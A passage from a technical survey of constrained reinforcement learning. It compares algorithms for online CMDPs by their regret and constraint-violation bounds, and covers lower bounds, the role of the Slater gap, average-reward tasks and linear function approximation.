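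Only the search can violate the constraints, and each search episode adds at most $H$ to the positive violation, so the total is constant. Counting the full $H$ for every episode overstates the violation, because the agent reduces its costs as it searches. With one constraint, the violation during the search is at most the policy learner's regret, which is of order $B\sqrt{n\ln n}$, apart from random variation.

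Even if the agent in the two-route example took the slow route every time, it would gain only 0.1 of slack per trip. At that rate, the allowance for chance alone would keep it searching for about 150,000 trips at $\delta=0.05$.

S-OPS can handle rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes, which raises the regret. In a process where the agent may be in any of the $S$ states at each step, the part that grows with $K$ is

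$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^4S\sqrt{AK}}{\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}}\Big).$$

When rewards are fixed, the policy found by the search can be passed to DOPE+ instead of S-OPS. This should reduce the regret to order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$, so not knowing a safe policy would add only a constant to the regret.

### A margin large enough for every episode

OptPess-PrimalDual compares the sum of its margins with the sum of its errors. This comparison cannot bound the positive violation, because a margin that is too large in one episode doesn't help in another where it is too small. FlexDOME (Qian Zuo, Zhiyong Wang and Fengxiang He, *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*) instead makes the margin at least as large as the error in each late episode.

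For this to work, the error in each episode must itself shrink, which it does not if the policy keeps swinging. FlexDOME therefore uses the entropy bonus and the quadratic term that Müller and colleagues added to the Lagrangian to damp the swings, with a weight $\mu_k$ that decreases over time. Let $\Phi_k$ measure the distance of the current policy and multiplier from the solution of the damped, tightened problem. Once the margin is below half the gap,

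$$\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big]_+\le\Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\frac{4H}{\zeta}\mu_k-\epsilon_k\Big]_+,$$

$$\big[V_r^{\pi^{*}}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big]_+\le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\mu_kH\ln A+\frac{H}{\zeta}\epsilon_k .$$

The margin reduces the bound on violation and increases the bound on lost reward.

FlexDOME uses a step size of $k^{-5/6}$, a damping weight of $k^{-1/6}$ and a margin proportional to $k^{-1/6}$ times a small power of a logarithm. The influence of the starting point on $\sqrt{\Phi_k}$ then falls as $k^{-1/2}$, and the error from the finite steps as $k^{-1/3}$. The slowest part is the error in the estimated model, which falls only as $k^{-1/6}$, like the effect of the damping. A margin that falls at this rate, with a large enough constant, eventually covers them all. The result is

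$$\mathrm{Viol}_+(K)\le\tilde O(1),\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_+(K)\le\tilde O(K^{5/6}).$$

The violation is "near-constant" because the $\tilde O$ may hide powers of $\ln K$.

The regret grows as $K^{5/6}$ because the margins add up to that order, so halving the bound on average regret takes 64 times as many episodes. Among damped methods, this rate still improves on the $K^{13/14}$ of Müller and colleagues and the $K^{6/7}$ that Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2024 for both regret and violation.

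The proof may have a gap. The stated bound on $\Phi_k$ has terms for the starting distance, the finite steps and the estimation errors, but none for the movement of the target in every episode as the margin and the damping shrink. The exponents hold only if this movement is small enough.

The constant is also enormous. The part of the margin that covers the damping is at least $(4H/\zeta)k^{-1/6}$, which falls below half the gap only after $(8H/\zeta^2)^6$ episodes. In the two-route example that is about $1.7\times10^{19}$ trips, and until then the proof bounds the violation only by $H$ per episode.

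A separate theorem covers the last policy. For a small target error $\varepsilon$, it sets the damping and the margin to order $\varepsilon$ and the step size to order $\varepsilon^3$. After order $\varepsilon^{-4}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ episodes, the policy is within order $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and does not exceed the limit. This rate appears to leave out the error from estimating the model. After $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes, typical estimation errors are of order $\varepsilon^2$. With damping of order $\varepsilon$, they make $\Phi_k$ of order $\varepsilon$, which gives an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Reducing that error to $\varepsilon$ would take about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes, which agrees with the exponent of $1/6$ in the other theorem.

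Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random processes with 20 states, five actions and five steps, averaging over five runs. Its violation per episode stayed near zero, while an undamped method and the method of Kitamura and colleagues kept swinging above the limit. Removing the damping from FlexDOME brought the swings back. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than the method of Kitamura and colleagues. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by $10^{-5}$, so the results suggest that a small margin works well in practice but give little evidence about the margin in the proof.

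### Comparing the four

| Algorithm | What the agent must know | Violation | Regret that grows with $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual (2021) | $c_0$ | Constant, signed | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\zeta$, signed |
| Safe PSRL (2023) | $c_0$ and a prior under which a cost of $c_0$ is always achievable | Constant, signed, on average over the prior | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/\zeta$, signed, on average over the prior |
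| CV-OPS (2025) | Nothing about safe policies beyond the existence of one | Constant, positive | $H^4S\sqrt{AK}/\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}$ |
| FlexDOME (2026) | $\zeta$, to cap the multiplier | Near-constant, positive | $K^{5/6}$, positive |

On paper, CV-OPS has the best combination of properties, since it assumes the least, bounds the positive violation and keeps regret at order $\sqrt K$. With fixed rewards, its regret bound also holds for positive regret, up to a constant, because every policy after the search is within the limit. For the same reason its last policy is safe, although its reward may be much lower than that of the best policy. FlexDOME adds a guarantee on the reward of the last policy. Its updates also take less computation, since it only evaluates and adjusts the current policy, while S-OPS solves a convex program over the extended occupancy measures in each episode.

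## Impossibility results and lower bounds

Every algorithm that keeps constraint violation low has some drawback. OptPess-LP and DOPE need a safe policy to start from, CV-OPS violates the constraint while it looks for one, and the regret bounds of all three have the Slater gap $\zeta$ in the denominator. Several lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid these drawbacks entirely. Most of the proofs construct two processes that produce nearly the same data but require different policies. An agent that can't tell them apart must do badly in at least one.

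The worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for ordinary Markov decision processes also applies to CMDPs. The other results concern how the constraint makes the problem harder.

### Why the first episode needs a safe policy

In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved that an algorithm that stays within the constraint limit in every round with high probability must, in general, have regret proportional to the number of rounds. They studied decision trees, but Stradi and colleagues point out that the result holds even in a bandit, which has only one state.

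Two changes to the two-route example illustrate the reason. Suppose first that the agent knows nothing about either route, and the limit is still 0.1. If the fast route always leads to a hazard and the slow route never does, a safe policy goes fast at most one time in ten. If the hazards are reversed, a safe policy goes fast at least nine times in ten. No policy meets both conditions, and the agent has to choose a policy before it has any data. Choosing the first policy at random doesn't help, because in one of the two cases the choice is unsafe with probability at least one half.

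Now suppose that the agent does know a safe policy, but one with no margin. The slow route earns nothing and has a hazard probability of exactly 0.1. The fast route earns 1 and has a hazard probability of 0.05, so the best policy always goes fast, but the agent doesn't know this. For all it knows, the fast route always leads to a hazard. Going fast with probability $x$ would then have an expected cost of

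$$0.1(1-x)+x = 0.1+0.9x,$$

which exceeds the limit for any $x$ above zero. The agent therefore takes the slow route, which teaches it nothing about the fast one. On the second trip it has the same information as on the first and must make the same choice, and so on forever. A guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ lets the agent gamble with probability $\delta$, but otherwise its regret after $K$ trips is $K$.

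Even a small margin lets the agent explore safely. If the hazard probability of the slow route were 0.09, the agent could go fast about once in 91 trips without exceeding the limit in the worst case, and it would learn from each fast trip. Similarly, in its first episode, S-OPS explores with probability $\zeta/(H-c_0)$ and otherwise plays the safe policy, which keeps the expected cost within the limit even if exploring incurs the maximum cost $H$.

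Stradi and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Doing nothing would be unsafe for an aircraft in flight, however. An agent that doesn't know a strictly safe policy has to accept some violation. Bernasconi and colleagues show that sublinear regret becomes possible again if the total violation only has to be sublinear, and CV-OPS has since reduced the violation to a constant.

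### Why an exact mixture costs order $\sqrt K$

An agent cannot guarantee that both regret and constraint violation stay small, even when it knows a policy that satisfies the constraints by a comfortable margin. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, construct two constrained MDPs such that any algorithm has regret or violation of order $H\sqrt K$ on at least one of them.

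In both, the agent makes a single choice at the first step. Zhou and colleagues require a minimum "utility", which translates into a cost as follows. Action $u$ earns 1 and costs 1 in each of the remaining $H-1$ steps. Action $v$ earns nothing. With probability $p$ it also costs nothing, and otherwise it costs ½ per step. The limit on expected cost is $\tfrac23(H-1)$. An agent that chooses $u$ with probability $x$ meets it as long as

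$$x \;\le\; x^{*}(p)=\frac{1+3p}{3(1+p)},$$

and since only $u$ earns anything, the best policy uses $x=x^{*}(p)$.

The two processes have $p=\tfrac12$ and $p=\tfrac12+1/\sqrt K$. For $K=10{,}000$, these values of $p$ are 0.50 and 0.51, and the best values of $x$ are 0.5556 and 0.5585. The agent learns about $p$ only in episodes where it chooses $v$. After about 4,400 such episodes, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.0075, so even after the last episode, an agent that knows $p$ is either 0.50 or 0.51 will guess wrong about one time in four.

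With $H=11$, an agent that always plays as if $p$ were 0.50 loses 294 units of reward if $p$ is actually 0.51. If it plays as if $p$ were 0.51 and $p$ is actually 0.50, it exceeds the limit by a total of 221. A policy halfway between these two has a regret of 147 in one process or a violation of 111 in the other. The difference between the two values of $x^{*}$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, but its effect adds up over $K$ episodes, so the totals grow as $\sqrt K$.

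To cover agents that change their policy as they learn, let $E$ be the event that the agent's $x$ is at or below the midpoint in at least half of the episodes. If $E$ occurs when $p=\tfrac12+1/\sqrt K$, the agent loses reward of order $H\sqrt K$. If $E$ fails to occur when $p=\tfrac12$, the violation is of order $H\sqrt K$. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality shows that at least one of these outcomes has a substantial probability:

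$$\Pr\nolimits_{\frac12+1/\sqrt K}(E)+\Pr\nolimits_{\frac12}(\text{not }E)\;\ge\;\tfrac12e^{-D}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the data distinguish the two processes. Each observation of $v$ adds about $2/K$ to $D$, and there are at most $K$ observations, so $D$ is at most about 2. The two probabilities therefore add up to at least 0.07. The published calculation drops the minus sign in the exponent, which makes its constant about 55 times too large, but the order $H\sqrt K$ is correct.

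A more serious problem is that Zhou and colleagues use expected signed sums, and their proof assumes that the agent's $x$ always lies between the two optimal values. Without this assumption, an agent can keep both signed measures small without ever learning $p$. It chooses $v$ whenever its total observed cost so far exceeds the limit, and $u$ otherwise. The total stays within one episode's cost of the limit, so the expected signed violation is at most of order $H$. Expected reward and expected cost both change linearly with the number of times the agent chooses $u$, so the expected signed regret is also at most of order $H$. But because the agent alternates between policies that are too risky and too cautious, its positive regret and positive violation grow in proportion to $K$. For the positive measures, the argument with the event $E$ works for every algorithm, with no assumption about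 $x$.

### Why a clear gap between policies doesn't help

Neither process looks difficult. Always choosing $v$ satisfies the constraint with a Slater gap of at least $\tfrac5{12}(H-1)$. Both actions are clearly necessary, because without $v$ an agent would exceed the limit by $\tfrac13(H-1)$ in every episode, and without $u$ it would earn no reward. Zhou and colleagues call such a process well separated.

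In an unconstrained problem, logarithmic regret is possible when there is a clear gap between the best policy and the rest. The agent has to find the best of finitely many deterministic policies, and once its estimates are good enough to rank them correctly, it plays the best one exactly and the remaining estimation errors add no regret. With a constraint, the best policy may be a mixture whose weights depend continuously on the unknown probabilities. An error of 0.001 in $p$ then gives an error of about 0.0003 in $x$, however large the gaps are. After $n$ observations the error in $p$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, and these errors add up to order $\sqrt K$.

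*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) reports the same effect in bandits whose rewards and costs are linear in the chosen action. Even when every suboptimal corner of the safe region is much worse than the best one, regret or violation must be of order $\sqrt K$, because the agent can't locate the best corner with arbitrary precision.

A gap does help with the rest of the policy, since an optimal policy needs at most one random decision per constraint. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm PRI first identifies the actions that such a policy needs, which takes a number of episodes of order $K^{1/4}$ up to logarithms. It then only has to learn the mixing weights. For well-separated processes, its regret is of order $H\sqrt K$ up to logarithms, and the leading term does not depend on $S$ or $A$. This is below the $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ lower bound for unconstrained problems but does not contradict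 it, because the hardest of those problems have gaps that shrink as $K$ grows.

PRI also has zero signed violation, which is consistent with the lower bound because an agent can take the whole loss as regret. In the example, an agent that always uses $x=0.5556$ satisfies the constraint for both values of $p$ and loses at most 294. PRI does much the same by tightening the constraint by $\log^2K/\sqrt K$. In a simulation with three states and three actions, its final policy had a utility of 2.016, above the required 2, and a reward of 1.561, compared with 1.573 for the best policy. Caution reduced the reward only slightly, but PRI had run for about 14 million episodes. When safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones, Zhou and colleagues prove only that a modified version of PRI has violation at most of order $H\sqrt K$, up to logarithms.

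### Why low violation makes a small Slater gap expensive

The bound of order $H\sqrt K$ does not contain $\zeta$, but the regret bounds of the safe algorithms do. Stradi and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable for any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. They construct two processes, each with one state and one constraint. If an algorithm's violation in one of them is below order $\sqrt K$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret in the other is at least of order

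$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}$$

with probability at least $\tfrac34-\delta$.

In both processes the agent chooses between working, which earns a reward of ½, and idling, which earns nothing. The limit on expected cost is ½, and idling has an expected cost of $\tfrac12-\zeta$. In the harmless process, working has an expected cost of exactly ½, so the best policy is to work all the time. In the risky process, working has an expected cost of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, so the agent has to idle some of the time to stay within the limit.

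Let $y_k$ be the probability of idling in episode $k$. In the risky process, the expected cost exceeds the limit by $\varepsilon-(\varepsilon+\zeta)y_k$. Adding this up over all episodes and rearranging gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_k=\frac{K\varepsilon-\mathrm{Viol}(K)}{\varepsilon+\zeta}.$$

Stradi and colleagues choose $\varepsilon=\tfrac14\sqrt{2/K}$, so that $K\varepsilon$ is about $0.35\sqrt K$. A violation below order $\sqrt K$ then hardly changes the right-hand side, and the agent must idle in about $K\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\zeta)$ episodes. With so small an $\varepsilon$, it cannot reliably tell the two processes apart. It therefore often idles about as much in the harmless process, where each idle episode costs it ½ for no benefit. (The published proof understates the Kullback–Leibler divergence by a factor of 2, so the probability should be nearer to 0.65 than to ¾.)

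The table shows the regret in the harmless process over 10,000 episodes for an agent that idles just enough to have zero total violation in the risky one.

| Slater gap $\zeta$ | Share of episodes spent idling | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 58 |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 171 |
| 0.03 | 11% | 527 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 1,306 |
| 0.001 | 78% | 3,898 |
| 0 | 100% | 5,000 |

For larger gaps, the regret is roughly proportional to $1/\zeta$. Once the gap falls to about $1/\sqrt K$, the regret is a fixed share of the 5,000 units available. With no gap, the agent never works, which is the same deadlock as on the slow route with a hazard probability of exactly 0.1.

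Knowing the safe policy doesn't help, because idling is the same in both processes, so even an agent that knows its cost exactly can't use it to tell them apart. Letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones doesn't help either, because the proof uses only the total violation. But allowing a violation of order $\sqrt K$ removes the difficulty. An agent that always works has no regret in the harmless process, and its violation in the risky one is $0.35\sqrt K$, or 35 over 10,000 episodes. OptCMDP allows a violation of this order, which is how it can have a regret bound that doesn't depend on $\zeta$.

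The theorem supports the factor $1/\zeta$ in the regret bounds of OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+, but not the larger factor $1/\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}$ in the bounds of S-OPS and CV-OPS. For a gap of $\zeta = 0.1$, these factors are 10 and 100. S-OPS and CV-OPS also handle rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The lower bound uses fixed rewards, so it leaves open whether changing rewards make the extra factor necessary.

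As with DOPE, the ratio $\rho$ may matter more than the gap. Here $\rho = 1/(2\zeta)$, so one could equally read the result as a lower bound of order $\rho\sqrt K$.

### How many episodes it takes to find a good policy

Sometimes only the final policy matters. The usual measure is then sample complexity, the number of episodes an agent needs before it can return a policy that, with high probability, earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Liu, Li and Yang distinguish two versions of the problem. Under relaxed feasibility, the expected cost of the returned policy may be as high as $\tau+\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed $\tau$. With one constraint and known rewards and costs, their algorithm needs

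$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\ \text{episodes (relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde O\Big(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\Big)\ \text{episodes (strict)},$$

where $\zeta$ is now the largest Slater gap of any policy. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=\zeta=1$, this is 8 million episodes under relaxed feasibility and 3.2 billion under strict feasibility, ignoring constants and logarithms.

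The extra factor $H^2/\zeta^2$ comes from the safety margin. If the agent plans with the limit lowered by $\Delta$, it loses at most $\Delta H/\zeta$ of reward per episode, as in the analysis of OptPess-PrimalDual. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon/2$, Liu, Li and Yang set

$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

The margin $\Delta$ also has to cover the learning errors, which add up to about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ episodes. $K\Delta$ must be at least that large, so $K$ must be at least about $SAH^3/\Delta^2$, which is of order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. Strict feasibility at accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about as many episodes as relaxed feasibility at the much finer accuracy $\zeta\varepsilon/H$.

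Strict feasibility applies only to the returned policy, and the agent may break the limit while it learns. The returned policy is chosen at random from the $K$ policies the agent has played, so it meets the limit only on average over that choice.

The relaxed result matches a lower bound that Omar Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved for unconstrained problems with online access, where the agent must play each episode in full from the start. Like the regret lower bound, this one applies to CMDPs. If small violations are acceptable, learning a CMDP with one constraint therefore takes no more episodes than learning an ordinary Markov decision process, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

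For strict feasibility, the comparison is with a lower bound by Sharan Vaswani, Lin Yang and Csaba Szepesvári. They assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. Their bound is for discounted problems with discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\Omega\Big(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\Big).$$

A lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn with a simulator also applies to online learning. A learner with a simulator can use it to generate episodes for an online algorithm, so an online algorithm that needed fewer samples than the bound would contradict it.

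The translation from discounted problems to episodes is less certain, because Liu, Li and Yang replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ by $H$ without a separate proof. An episode takes $H$ calls to the simulator, so turning a bound on calls into a bound on episodes should remove a factor of $H$. However, the transition probabilities in their setting may differ from step to step, so the agent has $H$ times as many to learn. The two effects probably cancel, as they do in unconstrained problems.

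If the translation is right, it also mostly settles how much the regret of DOPE+ can be improved. After $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, an algorithm with zero violation and regret $C\sqrt K$ can return one of its policies at random and be within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. The lower bound then requires $C$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{SAH^5}/\zeta$. For DOPE+, $C$ is $\sqrt{S^2AH^5}/\zeta$, which is larger only by a factor of $\sqrt S$. The factor $H/\zeta$ between its regret and that of unconstrained learning would then be unavoidable for algorithms with zero violation.

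### Why zero violation needs a Slater gap

The strict sample complexity goes to infinity as $\zeta$ goes to zero. This is a property of the problem rather than the algorithm, and it also affects offline learning, where the learner has to produce a policy from a fixed dataset.

In the two-route example with $\tau=0$, no policy has a positive Slater gap. Suppose the records contain 10,000 fast trips without a hazard. If the hazard probability were 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no hazards in that many trips, and any use of the fast route would break the limit. A learner that has to return a safe policy with probability 0.95 must therefore nearly always recommend the slow route after seeing these records. If the fast route has no hazard, this gives up the whole reward of 1 per trip. More records don't help, because for any number of clean trips there is a hazard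 probability small enough to have gone unnoticed. In general, therefore, a Slater gap is necessary for combining zero violation with near-optimal reward. The argument applies both to a learner with a simulator and to one that plays its own episodes, since each has only a finite number of observations.

A limit of $\tau=0.001$ leaves a small gap, and the same 10,000 clean trips would then be enough to recommend always going fast, because they show with 95 per cent confidence that the hazard probability is at most 0.0003. Under relaxed feasibility, the learner needs no gap. It could make the same recommendation from the same trips with $\tau=0$ and a permitted excess of $\varepsilon=0.001$.

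## Continuing tasks, large state spaces and continuous dynamics

The proofs for optimistic algorithms have so far assumed that every episode restarts from the same state, that the agent can count its visits to each state, and that the planner can list all the possible next states. Many tasks violate one of these assumptions, and each violation breaks a different step of the proof.

### Tasks without resets

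A wireless transmitter that has to keep its average delay low runs continuously, so long-run averages describe its performance better than totals per episode. The average reward of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J_r^{\pi}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and $J_c^{\pi}$ is the same average for cost. The agent maximises $J_r^{\pi}$ subject to $J_c^{\pi}\le\tau$, where $\tau$ and the Slater gap $\zeta$ now refer to a single step. If $J^{*}$ is the best average reward within the limit, the usual measures over $T$ steps are

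$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^{*}-r(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Viol}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c(s_t,a_t)-\tau\big).$$

Both use the rewards and costs that actually occur, and both are signed, so cheap steps can offset expensive ones.

In an episodic task, changing policy between episodes requires no transition steps because every episode starts from $s_1$. In a continuing task, a new policy starts in whatever state the old one reached. For example, suppose a machine has a fast mode, with reward 1 and cost 1 per step, and a slow mode, with no reward or cost. Changing mode takes one step, with no reward and a cost of 1. If average cost is limited to $\tau=0.5$, the machine should work in fast mode about half the time. But if it spends a share $w$ of its steps changing mode, its average reward can be at most $0.5-w$ within the cost limit. An agent that switched back and forth as often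 as OptDual-CMDP does would get no reward.

In general, the loss from a change of policy depends on the bias of each state, which is how far the total reward from that state runs ahead of or behind the long-run average. The span of the bias is the difference between its highest and lowest values. If a policy has the same average reward from every state, its total reward over a block of $H$ steps is within the span of $HJ_r^{\pi}$, so each change of policy can lose about that span. To keep regret of order $\sqrt T$, an agent can incur only about $\sqrt T$ such losses.

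The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. If two doors lock behind anyone who goes through, and only one leads to a rewarding room, the agent cannot find out which without risking all its later reward. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, therefore assume that the process is weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. A stronger assumption is that the process is ergodic, which means that every policy keeps returning to every state, so the agent collects data about the whole process whatever it does. The machine is weakly communicating but not ergodic, because it can stay in slow mode forever.

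A weakly communicating MDP with a constraint may have no optimal stationary policy, meaning one that always uses the same action probabilities in the same state. If the machine never changes mode, it either earns nothing or costs 1 per step. If it changes mode with a small probability, it earns slightly less than 0.5, and making that probability smaller always earns more. Chen and colleagues cite a textbook theorem for the existence of an optimal stationary policy, but the example shows that existence has to be assumed separately.

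### Why constraints break the usual proof

In the episodic proof, an error in the transition probabilities changes the planned value by at most $H$ times the size of the error, because the values of any two states differ by at most $H$. In a continuing task, the span of the planned bias replaces $H$, so the proof needs a bound on that span.

Jaksch and colleagues showed that without constraints this span is at most the diameter $D$ of the process. If one state's value exceeded another's by more than $D$, the agent could improve the plan by moving to the better state, which takes about $D$ steps and gives up at most $D$ in reward. Constraints may rule out this improvement, because moving to the better state or being there may violate them. The span of an optimistic plan could therefore be large even if the span of every policy in the true process is small.

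For ergodic processes, Chen and colleagues change the policy gradually instead of planning in an estimated model. They use rewards and costs observed under the current policy, with a Lagrange multiplier and a small safety margin. The regret is of order $\sqrt T$ and the signed violation is constant, whereas an earlier optimistic algorithm by Rahul Singh, Abhishek Gupta and Ness Shroff had bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ for both. The agent keeps each policy for a number of steps proportional to the product of the mixing time and the hitting time, and it must know both. The mixing time is the number of steps until the starting state has little influence, under the policy for which this takes longest. The hitting time is the inverse of the lowest long-run frequency with which any policy visits any state, so it is at least 1,000 if some policy visits a state once in a thousand steps.

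For weakly communicating processes, one approach divides the $T$ steps into blocks of $H$ steps and treats each block as an episode. A linear program over the block gives regret and constraint violation of order $T^{2/3}$. Adding limits on the span to the program reduces both to order $\sqrt T$. However, the program is then no longer convex, and nobody knows how to solve it efficiently.

The exponents come from a trade-off in the length of the blocks. Starting $T/H$ blocks costs up to one span each, while longer blocks magnify the other errors. Roughly,

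$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;\frac{T}{H}+G(H)\sqrt T,$$

where $G(H)$ is the magnification. If $G(H)=H$, the best block length is $T^{1/4}$ and the loss is of order $T^{3/4}$. This matches the block length and the rate of the efficient algorithm that Arnob Ghosh, Xingyu Zhou and Ness Shroff published in 2023 for processes with many states. If $G(H)=\sqrt H$, the best length is $T^{1/3}$ and the loss is of order $T^{2/3}$.

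| Efficient method for weakly communicating processes | Block length | Regret and signed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program (2022) | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Primal-dual, linear features (2023) | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Primal-dual with clipping, linear features (May 2026) | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| State augmentation (September 2026) | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |

Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) present the clipped method in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*. They first had to prove strong duality, because the occupancy measures of stationary policies may no longer form a convex set. In the machine example, spending half of all steps in each mode and never changing satisfies the conservation law, but no stationary policy does this. Yu and colleagues show that only some boundary points can be missing in this way. All interior points remain, so stationary policies can come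 arbitrarily close to the value of the linear program. All corners also remain, and for any fixed multiplier some corner is optimal. Strong duality follows from these two facts.

Their algorithm limits the planned values directly by clipping, which lowers any value that is too far above the lowest one. The remaining obstacle is the multiplier. It changes once per block, when the accumulated excess may be as large as $H$. With step size $\eta$ and a multiplier of size $\lambda$, these changes add a term of

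$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac TH\cdot H^2,$$

which is $\lambda\sqrt{HT}$ at the best step size. This is the case $G(H)=\sqrt H$.

### Including the violation in the state

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, remove the changing multiplier. Their algorithm SA-CVI-UCB adds a running total of the violation to the state,

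$$z_{t+1}=z_t+c(s_t,a_t)-\tau,\qquad z_1=0,$$

rounded to a grid with spacing $1/\sqrt T$. The agent then plans without a constraint, using the adjusted reward

$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}).$$

The penalty function $\Phi$ is zero for negative totals, grows quadratically at first and then becomes a straight line:

$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0, & z\le0,\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W), & 0<z\le W,\\[2pt] \Lambda(z-W/2), & z>W,\end{cases}\qquad \Lambda=\frac2\zeta,\quad W=\sqrt T .$$

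The slope of $\Phi$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. It rises from 0 to $2/\zeta$, twice the largest value the optimal multiplier $\lambda^{*}$ can have here. The slope therefore reaches $\lambda^{*}$ at a total of at most $\sqrt T/2$. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this one is part of the state, so planning can account for how it will change, and the reward function stays fixed. The linear part of $\Phi$ keeps the adjusted rewards bounded, which a purely quadratic penalty would not do.

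The agent has little more to learn than before. It knows the cost of every action, so it knows how $z$ changes. It can also pool its visits to a state-action pair over all values of $z$. After $n$ such visits, the usual exploration bonus of order $1/\sqrt n$ makes the values optimistic. Clipping limits how much the values differ between the original states at any fixed $z$. The true values of the optimal policy also satisfy this limit, so the clipped values remain optimistic.

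When the agent adds up the adjusted rewards, the penalties cancel except for the last, leaving the total reward minus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$. The optimistic argument therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)+\Phi(z_{T+1})\le\tilde O(\sqrt T).$$

The regret bound follows because $\Phi$ is never negative. For the violation bound, strong duality implies that exceeding the limit by one unit gains at most about $\lambda^{*}$ in reward. The penalty for a large total violation grows at least twice as fast as this gain, so a total much above $\sqrt T$ would contradict the inequality.

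With high probability, SA-CVI-UCB has regret and signed violation of order $\sqrt T$, up to factors that depend on $S$, $A$, the spans and, for the regret, $1/\zeta$. It is the first efficient algorithm with this guarantee for weakly communicating processes with finitely many states. Posterior sampling already had bounds of this order for communicating processes, but only on average over a prior. SA-CVI-UCB uses on the order of $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations, or about 23 trillion for 8 states, two actions and 32,000 steps, ignoring constants.

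The assumptions are fairly strong. The agent must know the rewards, the costs, a Slater gap and the spans of the optimal policy's reward and cost biases, and an optimal stationary policy must exist. The guarantee also allows cancellation, because there is no penalty while $z$ is negative. An agent that has been cautious for a while can use the accumulated slack for a run of high-cost steps.

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm over 32,000 steps in a process with eight states and two actions, averaging over ten runs. In part of the process the costly action earned the reward, so the agent had to trade reward against cost. SA-CVI-UCB had sublinear regret and violation, both lower than those of the clipped primal-dual method. Violation grew linearly for two earlier methods, the 2022 linear program and the 2023 primal-dual algorithm. The linear program allows each block to exceed its limit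 by the span of the cost bias, and with seven-step blocks the agent used this allowance about 4,600 times. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ theorem, because the block length increases with the planned length of the run but stays fixed during it.

The experiment used a much smaller bonus than the theorem, with a lower clipping level and no constants or logarithms. With the theorem's settings and $\delta=0.05$, the regret bound for this process over 32,000 steps would be above 50 million, although an agent can lose at most 32,000. Scaling the bonus down by up to a factor of ten still gave sublinear regret and violation, while each of the other methods had linear regret or violation for at least one scale.

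### State spaces too large to count

A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice. If each image is a state, each state's visit count stays at 0 or 1, and the intervals of OptCMDP never shrink. To learn anything, the agent has to generalise from one state to another.

A linear CMDP makes this possible through a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, for each state-action pair. Rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in these features:

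$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_{r,h},\qquad c_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_{c,h},\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi_h(s').$$

The agent must learn the vectors $\theta$ and, in some form, $\psi$. The finite problem is the special case $d=SA$, where each state-action pair has its own feature.

Estimating $\psi_h(s')$ separately for every next state would be hopeless, but the agent doesn't need to. For any function $V$ of the next state, the expected value of $V(s')$ is also linear in $\phi(s,a)$, with only $d$ unknown coefficients. The agent can fit these by least squares to the next states it has seen. Its exploration bonus is

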